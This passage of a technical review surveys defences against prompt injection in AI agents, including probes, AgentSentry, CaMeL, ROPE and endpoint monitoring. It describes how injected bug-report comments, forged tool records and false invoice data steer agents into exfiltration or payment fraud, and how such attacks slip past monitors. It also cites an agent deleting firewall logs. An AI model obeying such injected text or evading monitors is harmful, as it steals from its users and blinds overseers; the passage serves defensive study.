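Similarity did worse than the probe on seven of the nine models, and on GLM-4-9B it caught only 26% of hijacked runs. But it beat the probe on Gemma 3 12B (100% against 86%) and Qwen3-4B (96% against 93%). A company couldn't know in advance whether similarity would work on a new model.

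These results come from one simulated bank, and the paper doesn't describe keeping particular tasks or attacks out of the training data, so the probe may have learned features specific to those attacks. A 5% false-positive rate is also high for an agent. With 3.5 tool outputs per task, as in AgentDojo, about 16% of harmless tasks would have at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

### Exposure and obedience

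On three of the nine models, including Llama 3 8B, the attacks succeeded in every scenario, so the normal runs for those models can't include any in which the model read an injection and resisted it. Those runs presumably contained no injection at all. The probe could therefore have scored well just by detecting that injected text was present, without detecting whether it had influenced the model.

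Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. Their own probes, published in August, aim only to detect exposure. They labelled each point at which an agent was about to respond by whether the latest tool output contained an injection, regardless of whether the agent later obeyed it. This labelling also makes it possible to train a probe for a model that resists nearly every attack and so would supply few hijacked runs to learn from.

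The study covered eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The researchers trained each probe on eight combinations of office environment, attack and developer instructions, and tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The probes' AUC (area under the curve) ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. The probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks without retraining.

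This is much better evidence that probes can recognise unfamiliar attacks. It isn't directly comparable with the 97.12% figure, because a detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate, as Prompt Guard 1 did.

Dong and colleagues also had a language model rewrite injections until they succeeded against the agent. The probe for Qwen3-8B still separated these injections from harmless text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. Qwen3-8B's hidden states thus contained a clear sign of the attack even though the model followed the injected instructions.

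They used this sign to trigger a defence. When the probe's score is high, the software begins the model's response with a short passage of reasoning about injections, and the model continues from there. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. A false alarm adds some unnecessary reasoning, which is much less disruptive than stopping the task.

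Companies that rent a closed model can't read its activations, so Dong and colleagues tested a possible substitute. They passed records of other models' runs through Qwen3-8B and applied the probe built for Qwen3-8B, which did about as well as the probes built for those models. A company could use the same method to screen the text a closed model receives, but it would learn only whether the text probably contains an injection. Qwen3-8B's hidden states can't show whether a different model will follow the injection.

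### Comparing the action with and without the text

A causal test needs only the ability to run the model again, so it works with a rented model. In its simplest form, it measures how much the outside text raises the probability of a proposed action:

influence = P(action | task, text) − P(action | task)

The first term is the probability that the agent proposes the action given both the user's request and the outside text. The second is the probability given the request alone.

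In the invoice example, suppose an attacker sends an email telling the agent to use a different account. The agent proposes a payment to the attacker's account in 90 of 100 trial runs with the email in the prompt, and in none without it, because it has then never encountered the account number. The email's influence is 0.90 − 0 = 0.90.

Suppose there is no attack, and the mailbox contains only the genuine invoice. The agent proposes a payment to the genuine account in 98 of 100 runs with the invoice and in none without it. The influence is 0.98, which is higher than in the attack. An alarm set to trigger at 0.5 would catch the fraud but also flag almost every genuine invoice.

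### Tasks that depend on outside text

The main objection to these tests is that many tasks properly depend on outside text, as in the invoice example, so influence alone doesn't prove an attack. If an employee tells an agent to carry out the request in a support ticket, the ticket should determine nearly everything the agent does.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call these context-dependent tasks in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They reviewed 78 papers on prompt injection and found that defences and benchmarks largely overlook such tasks. On a benchmark without them, a defence can score well by keeping the agent from using outside text at all.

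Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of context-dependent task, and tested eight defences on it. None combined strong, explainable security with high task completion and low delay. Some defences that control the agent's actions cost up to three times as much as running the agent without them, and some refused so readily that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), outside text may guide how an agent does a task but can't by itself authorise a departure from it. This rule works well for the invoice, since the employee asked for only one payment. It is less helpful when the employee delegates the whole decision. If a ticket asks for a password reset and someone has added a request for the customer list, both requests come from the ticket that the employee told the agent to follow. *ARGUS* (2026) observes that treating outside text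 purely as data fails in such cases, because the user's request doesn't contain enough information to choose an action.

Better text classifiers may not solve this either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives the example of two versions of a business email that differ in one clause. Neither contains the usual injection phrases, and classifiers told them apart at close to chance.

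### Removing only the instructions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, try to avoid the objection by removing less. Their system deletes only the passages meant to control the agent and leaves the facts in place, rather than comparing the agent's action with what it would do with no outside text. In the invoice example, the amount and the genuine account number would remain, so the agent could still make the right payment.

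AgentSentry runs each time a tool returns a result, before the agent's next action takes effect:

1. It saves the current state of the task and records the action that the agent proposes.
2. It replaces the user's request with a fixed prompt. This prompt asks the model whether the tool output tries to direct the agent, which exact words do so, and what action they would cause.
3. It deletes those words from a copy of the tool output. Ordinary code does the deletion, so no model rewrites the rest.
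4. It runs the model again on the cleaned copy, once with the user's request and once with the fixed prompt. None of the proposed tool calls takes effect.
5. It compares the tool calls, including every argument. If the agent's proposed action disappears after the cleaning, and so does the action found in step 2, AgentSentry treats the agent as hijacked.
6. The agent then continues from the cleaned text. AgentSentry allows an action with outside effects only if company policy permits it and the request, trusted records or remaining text support its details.

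In the reported tests, AgentSentry ran each version once with random sampling switched off. The probabilities were therefore either 0 or 1, and the score showed only whether the action had survived the cleaning. Two further rules cover slower attacks. One looks for a trend across the last three tool outputs, and the other raises an alarm if the agent later actually proposes an action found in step 2.

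Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo with three kinds of injection and 949 attacks per model. The table averages the attack results over the three kinds.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, AgentSentry | Attacked tasks completed safely, no defence | Attacked tasks completed safely, AgentSentry | Harmless tasks with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
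| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0% | 50.4% | 74.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% | 0% | 40.2% | 71.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 0% | 57.7% | 82.5% | 4.1% |

None of the 949 attacks succeeded, but the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 0.39%, at 95% confidence. The false-positive rates are less certain because there were only 97 harmless tasks. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, there were five wrong interventions, so the true rate could be as high as almost 12%.

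After an alarm, a monitor can let the agent continue from cleaned text instead of ending the task. With Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry completed 92% of attacked office tasks this way, compared with 55% when the researchers changed it to stop at every alarm. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry lowered Qwen3-Max's completion rate from 85.6% to 80.4% and GPT-4o's from 78.4% to 76.3%.

Comparisons with similar systems support deleting as little as possible. AttriGuard, which reruns the agent with all outside text weakened, intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. CausalArmor, which measures the influence of whole passages and cleans the most influential ones, intervened in 45% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, so their system might do less well in independent tests.

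With the extra runs, harmless tasks took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used two and a half times as many tokens. A company would incur this overhead on every task, including the great majority with no attack. The models in the table are fairly old, and the same overhead would prevent fewer thefts with a newer model.

AgentSentry did worse when the harmful action came long after the injection. In a separate test with delayed attacks and instructions spread across several sources, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and the system wrongly intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks. The cleaning works only if AgentSentry can still find the words that influenced the agent.

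Zhang and colleagues also adapted attacks to AgentSentry's mechanism. Of the 19 that worked on an unprotected agent, two still worked against AgentSentry. In both, the outside text presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. It contained no instruction, so step 3 had nothing to delete.

### False data without an instruction

If a cleaning company's invoice shows an attacker's account number, an agent can follow the employee's instructions exactly and still pay the attacker. *SPA* (2026) describes this possibility. Earlier benchmarks lacked tasks in which the attacker substitutes a value within the user's own task, so *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) adds 78 of them.

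Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a narrower version, which they call agent data injection, in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The attacker disguises text as a record that the agent's own tools produced, such as the name of a message's sender or the result of an earlier check. The model then relies on the false record as if it came from the tool.

They demonstrated this on several commercial agents, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. In one demonstration, a false record made it appear that a coding agent had already examined a proposed change and found it harmless. The agent relied on that record when it explained the change to the developer and asked for approval. A developer who trusted the explanation would have approved malicious code.

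Choi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo. Without added defences, 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 agent data injections, so training a model to ignore outside instructions evidently doesn't teach it which facts to trust.

Monitors designed to detect instructions did little better. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck, a judge that looks for signs that an agent has abandoned the user's goal, allowed 94 of them, as might be expected, since the agent was still pursuing that goal. The two studies of activation probes used attacks that contain instructions, so they don't show whether probes can detect attacks without them.

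One low-overhead defence adds an unpredictable label to the name of each genuine field, so an attacker can't easily imitate one. In a separate test on six models, it lowered the attack success rate on structured records from 31–43% to at most 3%. It can't protect free text, which has no named fields, and it doesn't help if a genuine field contains a false value, such as an account number on a forged invoice.

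Choi and colleagues tested defences on AgentDojo, and only the strictest version of a system called CaMeL stopped all 108 attacks. The other defences let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of the attacks.

### A planner that never reads the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, controls where data can go instead of looking for signs of an attack. It splits the agent's work between two language models. One, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a program that lists the tool calls to make. The other extracts values from outside text but cannot call tools.

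For the invoice, the planner might write a program that searches the mailbox, has the second model extract the account number and amount, and calls the payment tool with them. An instruction in the email can't add a tool call to the program, because the planner never reads the email. The second model might follow the instruction, but it can only return a wrong value.

CaMeL handles wrong values by recording the source of each value. Before the payment call, a policy can check the account number's source and refuse the payment or ask the employee to approve it. In Choi and colleagues' results, the version that separated the two models but lacked this step failed to stop agent data injection, because the attacker's value still reached the payment tool.

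Tracking only the values that pass directly from one step to the next wasn't enough either, because outside text can also affect an action indirectly, for example by determining which branch of the program runs. The strict version tracks these indirect effects too. Choi and colleagues warn that such detailed tracking often makes agents less useful, especially with long or disorganised material such as web pages.

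The larger drawback is that the planner must decide what to do before the outside text has been read. It can write a program for paying an invoice, but not for carrying out a request written in a ticket. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. CaMeL completed none of them. Three of *ROPE*'s authors had helped create AgentDyn, and the benchmark concentrates on the kind of task that suits CaMeL least, so the result shouldn't be taken as typical of office work.

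*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls tasks that must act on outside text the deepest open problem for such defences. CaMeL handles such tasks by asking the user, but people who receive many approval requests may stop reading them, and an attacker can try to mislead the user as well as the model. CaMeL can also leak some information indirectly, for instance through whether a program stops with an error. It also does not try to prevent harm that consists only of text, such as a misleading summary.

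### Choosing the rules for each task

Like CaMeL, ROPE, published in August 2026, focuses on where information comes from, but it lets the agent read outside text and change its plan. It checks only the details of actions that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment.

The developers first list every tool that can change or send something, mark its sensitive details and give each a default rule. For each task, a language model then reads the user's request and trusted account information, but no tool outputs, and adjusts the rules where necessary. A rule can require a value to appear in one of these places:

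- the user's own request or account identity
- a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, such as email from a particular sender
- protected records of the user's own activity, such as past payments

While the agent works, ordinary code labels each text with its source, based on information from the platform, not claims in the text. Before a sensitive action, another piece of code checks that each restricted value appears in a permitted source. This check uses no language model, so an attacker can't get an account number accepted by rewording the injection.

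In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to summarise a document that Lily shared by email and send her the summary. The request doesn't include her address. ROPE accepts the address from Lily's own email because the user named her and the platform can confirm who sent the email. An address that appeared only on an unauthenticated web page would fail the check.

Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with fixed rules on AgentDyn to measure how much choosing rules for each task helps. They used GPT-4o mini as the agent and 560 attack cases.

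| Rule for sensitive values | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Accept any value found during the task | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| Default rules only | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Accept only values in the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| ROPE, with rules chosen for each task | 36.7% | 0.3% |

ROPE completed about as many tasks as the most permissive rule and was almost as secure as the strictest. It still failed about a fifth of the tasks that the unprotected agent could complete. DRIFT, the best of the competing systems, completed 18.3%. Across four agent models, between 0.2% and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against ROPE.

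ROPE also stopped every attack when Ma and colleagues tested it with three agent models and spread the attacker's goal over several steps. The delay helps the attacker little because the harmful value still comes from the same source. AgentSentry had difficulty with delayed attacks, which suggests that resisting them is a strength of provenance rules, though the two systems faced different tests.

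Checking a value requires little computing, and ROPE adds only one model call per task to choose the rules. But the results depend on which model makes that call. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. When they used three cheaper models instead, the rate of successful attacks rose to between 1.6% and 5.8%, and the agent completed at most 23.3% of harmless tasks. Preventing the cheaper models from loosening any default rule eliminated successful attacks but lowered task completion further, to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

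ROPE blocked the payment of an electricity bill in one harmless task. The user had told the agent to download the bill and follow its payment instructions. The company's account number appeared only in the bill, and ROPE rejected it because its check could not distinguish a real bill from a forged one. ROPE's most common kind of mistaken refusal was rejecting a legitimate value that appeared only in text an outsider could have written. Across both benchmarks, 83 of 411 harmless runs failed after such a refusal.

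Most of the remaining successful attacks were outside what the rules cover. Of the 51 across all the models and both benchmarks, 23 made the agent recommend a particular hotel to its user, which involves no tool call. Another 21 put harmful content into something the agent was allowed to send, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let untrusted text supply a sensitive value, and the rules allowed the attacker's value.

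Ma and colleagues didn't test ROPE against Choi and colleagues' attacks. ROPE should stop a false record that supplies a new recipient, because the source labels don't depend on how the model interprets the text. It probably wouldn't stop the false code review. The user had named the change to approve, so the change's identifier would pass the check even though the agent had never examined the code. A company could prevent such an approval by requiring a log entry from the review tool itself before the agent can approve a change.

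ROPE also needs reliable information about who wrote each text, but many workplace systems supply it only for some of their data. A document that several people can edit may arrive with no record of who wrote each sentence, and ROPE must then treat the whole document as untrusted.

When ROPE refuses a payment, the bill could go to a person, who would phone the company to check the new account number. After the first approved payment, the number would be in the user's protected payment records, so ROPE could accept it the next month. An attacker's email announcing a change of account would still fail the check, and so would a genuine one until someone confirmed it.

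## What endpoint and network sensors record of an agent

Unlike ROPE and CaMeL, an endpoint sensor doesn't require a company to change the software around its agent, because it records what every program on a computer does. Many companies already have one on each machine. But vendors designed these sensors to catch malware, and an agent's ordinary work produces many of the same records as malware does.

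### Why agents weaken the usual signals

A sensor records which program started which. A word processor that starts a shell (a program that runs text commands) is suspicious, because editing a document rarely requires one. The sensor also records which files each program opens and which addresses it contacts. An unfamiliar program that opens the browser's saved passwords and then connects to a new server should trigger an alarm, even if no scanner recognises its code. Some sensors also compare activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal for that computer or user.

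These signals work because most programs do only a few kinds of things, but a coding agent starts shells, searches folders, installs packages and contacts unfamiliar websites to carry out its user's requests. Its tasks change from day to day, so a baseline broad enough to cover them will also cover much of what malware does.

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied the related problem of finding agents that employees run without approval. They call two programs behavioural twins if both start the same processes and make the same pattern of connections, but one contacts an AI provider and the other an ordinary web service. A detector that ignores the names of programs and services must flag both twins or neither.

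One study tested 12 simulated agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads on one Windows computer. Two rules based on shells and open connections flagged every harmless workload that resembled an agent. The study's own tool also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider. With administrator rights, it caught 11 of the 12 agents and flagged none of the harmless workloads. With only nine harmless workloads, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

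Identifying the provider shows that an agent is running, but not whether someone has hijacked the agent, because a hijacked agent is still the same program connected to the same provider.

### The same six events from two tasks

An endpoint sensor could record the same six events for a legitimate upload and a malicious one. In the legitimate case, an employee asks a coding agent to repair a nightly job that can no longer upload files to the company's project on a code-hosting site, and points it to a bug report where a colleague has suggested a test upload. In the malicious case, the employee asks the agent to correct a wrongly displayed date and points it to a different report, where a stranger has added a comment telling the agent to upload the project's settings file to the stranger's own project on the same site.

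| Event in the sensor's record | Repair task | Injected task | Extra field that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts a shell | Normal for the task | Normal for the task | None |
| The shell downloads a bug report | The employee asked for it | The employee asked for it | None |
| A program reads the settings file, which contains an upload key | The test needs the key | Correcting a date doesn't | User request |
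| The agent writes a short script | A colleague suggested the test | A stranger told the agent to do it | Source of the instruction |
| The script runs | It carries out the colleague's suggestion | It carries out the stranger's instruction | Source of the instruction |
| The script sends a few kilobytes to the code-hosting site over an encrypted connection | To the company's project | To the stranger's project | Destination, including the account |

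The user request is the least reliable of these fields. If the employee had asked for the upload repair on both days, reading the key would have fit the request both times. The source is better evidence, but strangers also post useful fixes in bug reports, so an alarm on every outside suggestion would often be wrong. The destination requires the least interpretation, because the company knows which accounts it owns. But a list of approved sites wouldn't distinguish the two uploads, because both went to the same site.

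*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a different system from AgentSentry, collects a source field by requiring the model to output where each detail of a tool call came from. This is easy to add to an existing agent, but the same model has read the stranger's comment, and a successful injection might make it give a false source. Having ordinary code attach the label, as in ROPE, avoids this risk.

### How AgentSight connects the two records

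*AgentSight* is designed to supply the missing context without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small monitoring programs to the operating system. One set attaches to the agent's encryption library and copies each prompt just before encryption and each response just after decryption, so AgentSight can read the model traffic without breaking the encryption. Another set records new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent and the programs it started, directly or indirectly.

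AgentSight then uses three clues to link a model's response to later events:

- **Parentage:** the agent, or a program it started, performed the action.
- **Timing:** the action came within a short window after the response, between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the action.

A second language model reads the combined record, looks for actions that don't fit the agent's task, and explains its conclusion.

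With AgentSight running, Claude Code took 0.4% to 4.9% longer on three programming tasks, or 2.9% on average. These are rough estimates, because each task was run only three times with AgentSight and three times without it. The largest difference was about a second on a 23-second task, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much. The figures cover only the delay to the agent, not the cost of the second model.

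The paper reports one staged attack. The researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with hidden text. The text made the agent read a system file that lists user accounts and send it to an outside server, as though this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

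In another case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same mistake, and the second model identified the loop. In a third, AgentSight showed that six agents working on one project were delaying each other by locking shared files.

These cases show that the method works, but not how reliably, since the paper gives no detection or false-positive rate. The staged theft was also conspicuous, because building a program doesn't require sending a list of user accounts to a stranger. The second model reads the attacker's text too, which could influence its judgement. Because it runs separately to avoid delaying the agent, its alarm may come after the data has left.

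In the bug-report example, AgentSight should capture all three missing fields. The prompt contains the request and the stranger's comment, and the model's response contains the script with its destination. The second model would still have to judge whether the comment was a reasonable suggestion.

### Following an agent's work through a file

An agent can also affect a program that it didn't start, for example by writing a file that a scheduled job opens an hour later, after the agent has finished. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows such chains by marking the agent's process inside the operating system. The mark spreads to any program the process starts, any file a marked program writes, and any program that later reads that file. When a marked program ends, its parent gets the mark too.

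In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. A log of the agent's own calls traced the chain of events only as far as the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs and added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time. Every run used the same prepared chain, so the result shows that the reconstruction is repeatable but not how the system would perform on a busy office computer.

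The marks could spread too widely there, because a backup program that reads one marked file becomes marked, and so does everything it writes afterwards. Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts, so a mark shows that an agent may have influenced a file but not whose instructions the agent was following. The marks disappear when the computer restarts, which could easily happen during SANDWORM_MODE's delay of two to four days.

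### A worm that resembled developer tools

CrowdStrike had a similar problem writing detections for that worm, and its July 2026 account explains why it abandoned five of the 14 behaviours it examined. The worm spread through the same Git and package-publishing commands that a busy build server runs thousands of times a day. Its file-erasing routine resembled ordinary clean-up jobs, and its search for AI tools looked the same as the checks that many developer tools run on themselves. CrowdStrike doubts that better signatures can easily solve this, because companies install these tools to run arbitrary commands. CrowdStrike sells endpoint sensors, so it has little reason to exaggerate what they miss.

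Vendors' claims about the scale of the problem are harder to interpret. In its annual threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) claims that detection leads (records that may deserve a closer look) triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. Without the starting numbers, we can't tell whether agents account for more than a small share of all leads.

Most leads also don't result in a customer notification. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* reports CrowdStrike's totals as more than 14 million leads a day and more than 36,000 customer notifications a year. That is roughly 140,000 leads for each notification.

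### Learning the usual order of tool calls

A baseline may work better for an agent that does one job in a fixed way. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, build one from the log of a tool gateway, so they don't need the agent's prompts or reasoning:

1. TraceAegis studies normal runs to find which tools come before others and which can change places.
2. It divides the runs into short sequences, such as recording a symptom and then suggesting a specialist.
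3. A language model summarises when each sequence is appropriate. Knee pain, for example, leads to orthopaedics.
4. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis checks whether its sequences have occurred before and, if so, whether the conditions fit.

It was tested on two simulated agents, one that directed patients to clinic departments and one that handled purchase requests. For each agent, half of the 300 abnormal runs contained an unfamiliar sequence. The other half followed a familiar sequence in the wrong circumstances, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

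The table below compares how two language models judged the runs with and without TraceAegis. The paper doesn't state false-positive rates, so those in the table are calculated from its other figures, assuming each test used 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs.

| Agent and judging model | Abnormal runs caught, model alone | Abnormal runs caught, TraceAegis | Implied FPR, model alone | Implied FPR, TraceAegis |
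|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

TraceAegis caught far more abnormal runs, but its false-positive rate was higher in three of the four comparisons. This is less visible in the paper's overall scores because half of the test runs were abnormal. If one run in 1,000 were abnormal, even TraceAegis's lowest false-positive rate in the table, 3.3%, would produce about 34 false alarms for each correct one.

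The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software flaws while the company's testers attacked the agent. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 runs in which the sequence of steps had been manipulated. In one attack, text hidden in a public project's settings file made the agent write its report before it had verified the results. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this test.

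The company's agent normally followed five stages in the same order, so a change of order is easy to notice, but a general coding agent has no such routine. The two tasks in the bug-report example also have identical sequences, so TraceAegis could tell them apart only if its conditions covered the destination or the reason for reading the key.

### Signals that still work

A list of permitted destinations can work even when the agent's behaviour looks normal. In the injected task, a rule that allowed uploads only to the company's own project would have stopped the theft at the last event. The company must enforce the rule where the account name is readable, such as at the tool gateway or on a company server that decrypts outgoing traffic. A script started by the agent may bypass the tool gateway, so the company also has to block direct connections. It must also check whether an approved service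 can forward data elsewhere, as the Microsoft service in EchoLeak did.

An attempt to log in with a decoy credential, such as the fake login key suggested as a defense against SANDWORM_MODE, is strong evidence of theft even if the earlier events looked ordinary, since no task requires it. Reading the decoy is weaker evidence, because an agent may open it by accident while searching a whole project for a word.

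The stranger in the example asked for the settings file, so a decoy in another folder would have recorded nothing. A decoy key inside that file would have been stolen along with the real key, and any attempt to use the decoy would have raised an alarm. The decoy should appear to belong to a service that the project doesn't use, so that the agent has no reason to try it during a genuine repair. The alarm comes after the theft, but it can alert the company to replace the real key.

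Alerts on changes to an agent's settings can come earlier. Coding assistants keep their lists of MCP servers in files at known locations, so a sensor can record when a program changes one of those files. The alert is more useful if it names the program, because a developer adding a server is less worrying than a newly installed package doing so. CrowdStrike notes that companies first need to learn how often such changes happen in normal work. Companies also need to cover settings files inside projects, where Miasma placed its hooks. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their tool reads only the files in the user's profile, so it misses servers that a project declares.

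Separate identities for agents make all these records easier to interpret. If an agent uses an employee's account, a company database's log may not show whether the agent or the employee opened a record. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on adopting AI agents, which six government agencies from five countries published on 1 May 2026. The guidance, available on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the permissions it needs. In the example, an account for correcting dates wouldn't need access to the upload key, and the refused attempt to read it would be a useful warning.

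A separate identity still doesn't show who influenced the agent. The guidance describes a purchasing agent that an attacker controls through a compromised tool. The payments it approves appear legitimate in the audit log because the agent is trusted.

### Encrypted traffic and agents on other computers

Without decryption, a network sensor may be unable to identify an AI provider from its address, because many providers share delivery networks with unrelated websites. Canale and Soulis could connect such an address to a provider only while the computer's DNS cache held the lookup of the provider's name, which was one to five minutes. In their test, about one in three scans detected an agent that connected intermittently. A model that runs on the employee's own computer needs no outside connection.

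The size and timing of encrypted messages can still reveal their topic. Canale and Soulis cite researchers who inferred the topic of 53% of an AI assistant's responses this way. That might help an investigator work out what an agent was doing, but not whether its user or someone else had asked for it.

Some agents run entirely on a provider's computers. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits files and runs tests there, so a sensor on the employee's laptop records neither. The company has to get the agent's prompts and commands from the provider's log. The company can still record what the agent does in the company's own systems, and those actions are easy to find if the agent has its own account.

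### What to log and how long to keep it

The joint guidance recommends logging prompts, tool calls, memory use, decisions and actions, along with the information each tool retrieved. It also advises companies to compare an agent's stated intentions with its observed behaviour, much as AgentSight does. These recommendations are sensible, but the guidance gives no error rates for the monitoring.

The guidance also advises against letting agents write to their own logs. In one of its examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and destroys evidence. The guidance recommends that a person review any request to delete a log.

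Companies must also keep logs long enough to cover delayed attacks such as SANDWORM_MODE, but complete agent logs are large and repetitive, according to the guidance. A company could keep the full record for a few weeks and a merged version for longer. AgentSight's merging reduced the number of log entries from the staged attack by 93%, though a merged record may omit a detail that an investigator later needs.

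### Employee privacy

A monitor like AgentSight reads everything an employee writes to the agent, which may include private matters or complaints about a manager. Canale and Soulis designed their tool to avoid reading prompts or file contents, but they point out that its hourly findings still form a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

They note that in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits employers to the personal data they need. They advise a company to assume that it needs a formal privacy risk assessment before putting such a sensor on every laptop. They also argue that an employee's consent is a poor legal basis for monitoring, because few employees are free to refuse. In France, employers must tell staff about the monitoring in advance, and those with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council.

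Of the three fields that separated the repair from the theft, the request probably reveals the most about the employee, because it is in the employee's own words. The destination usually reveals little, and the source may be a web page or a stranger's comment. A company could record the destination and source of every sensitive action and keep the request encrypted unless an alarm gives an investigator a reason to read it.
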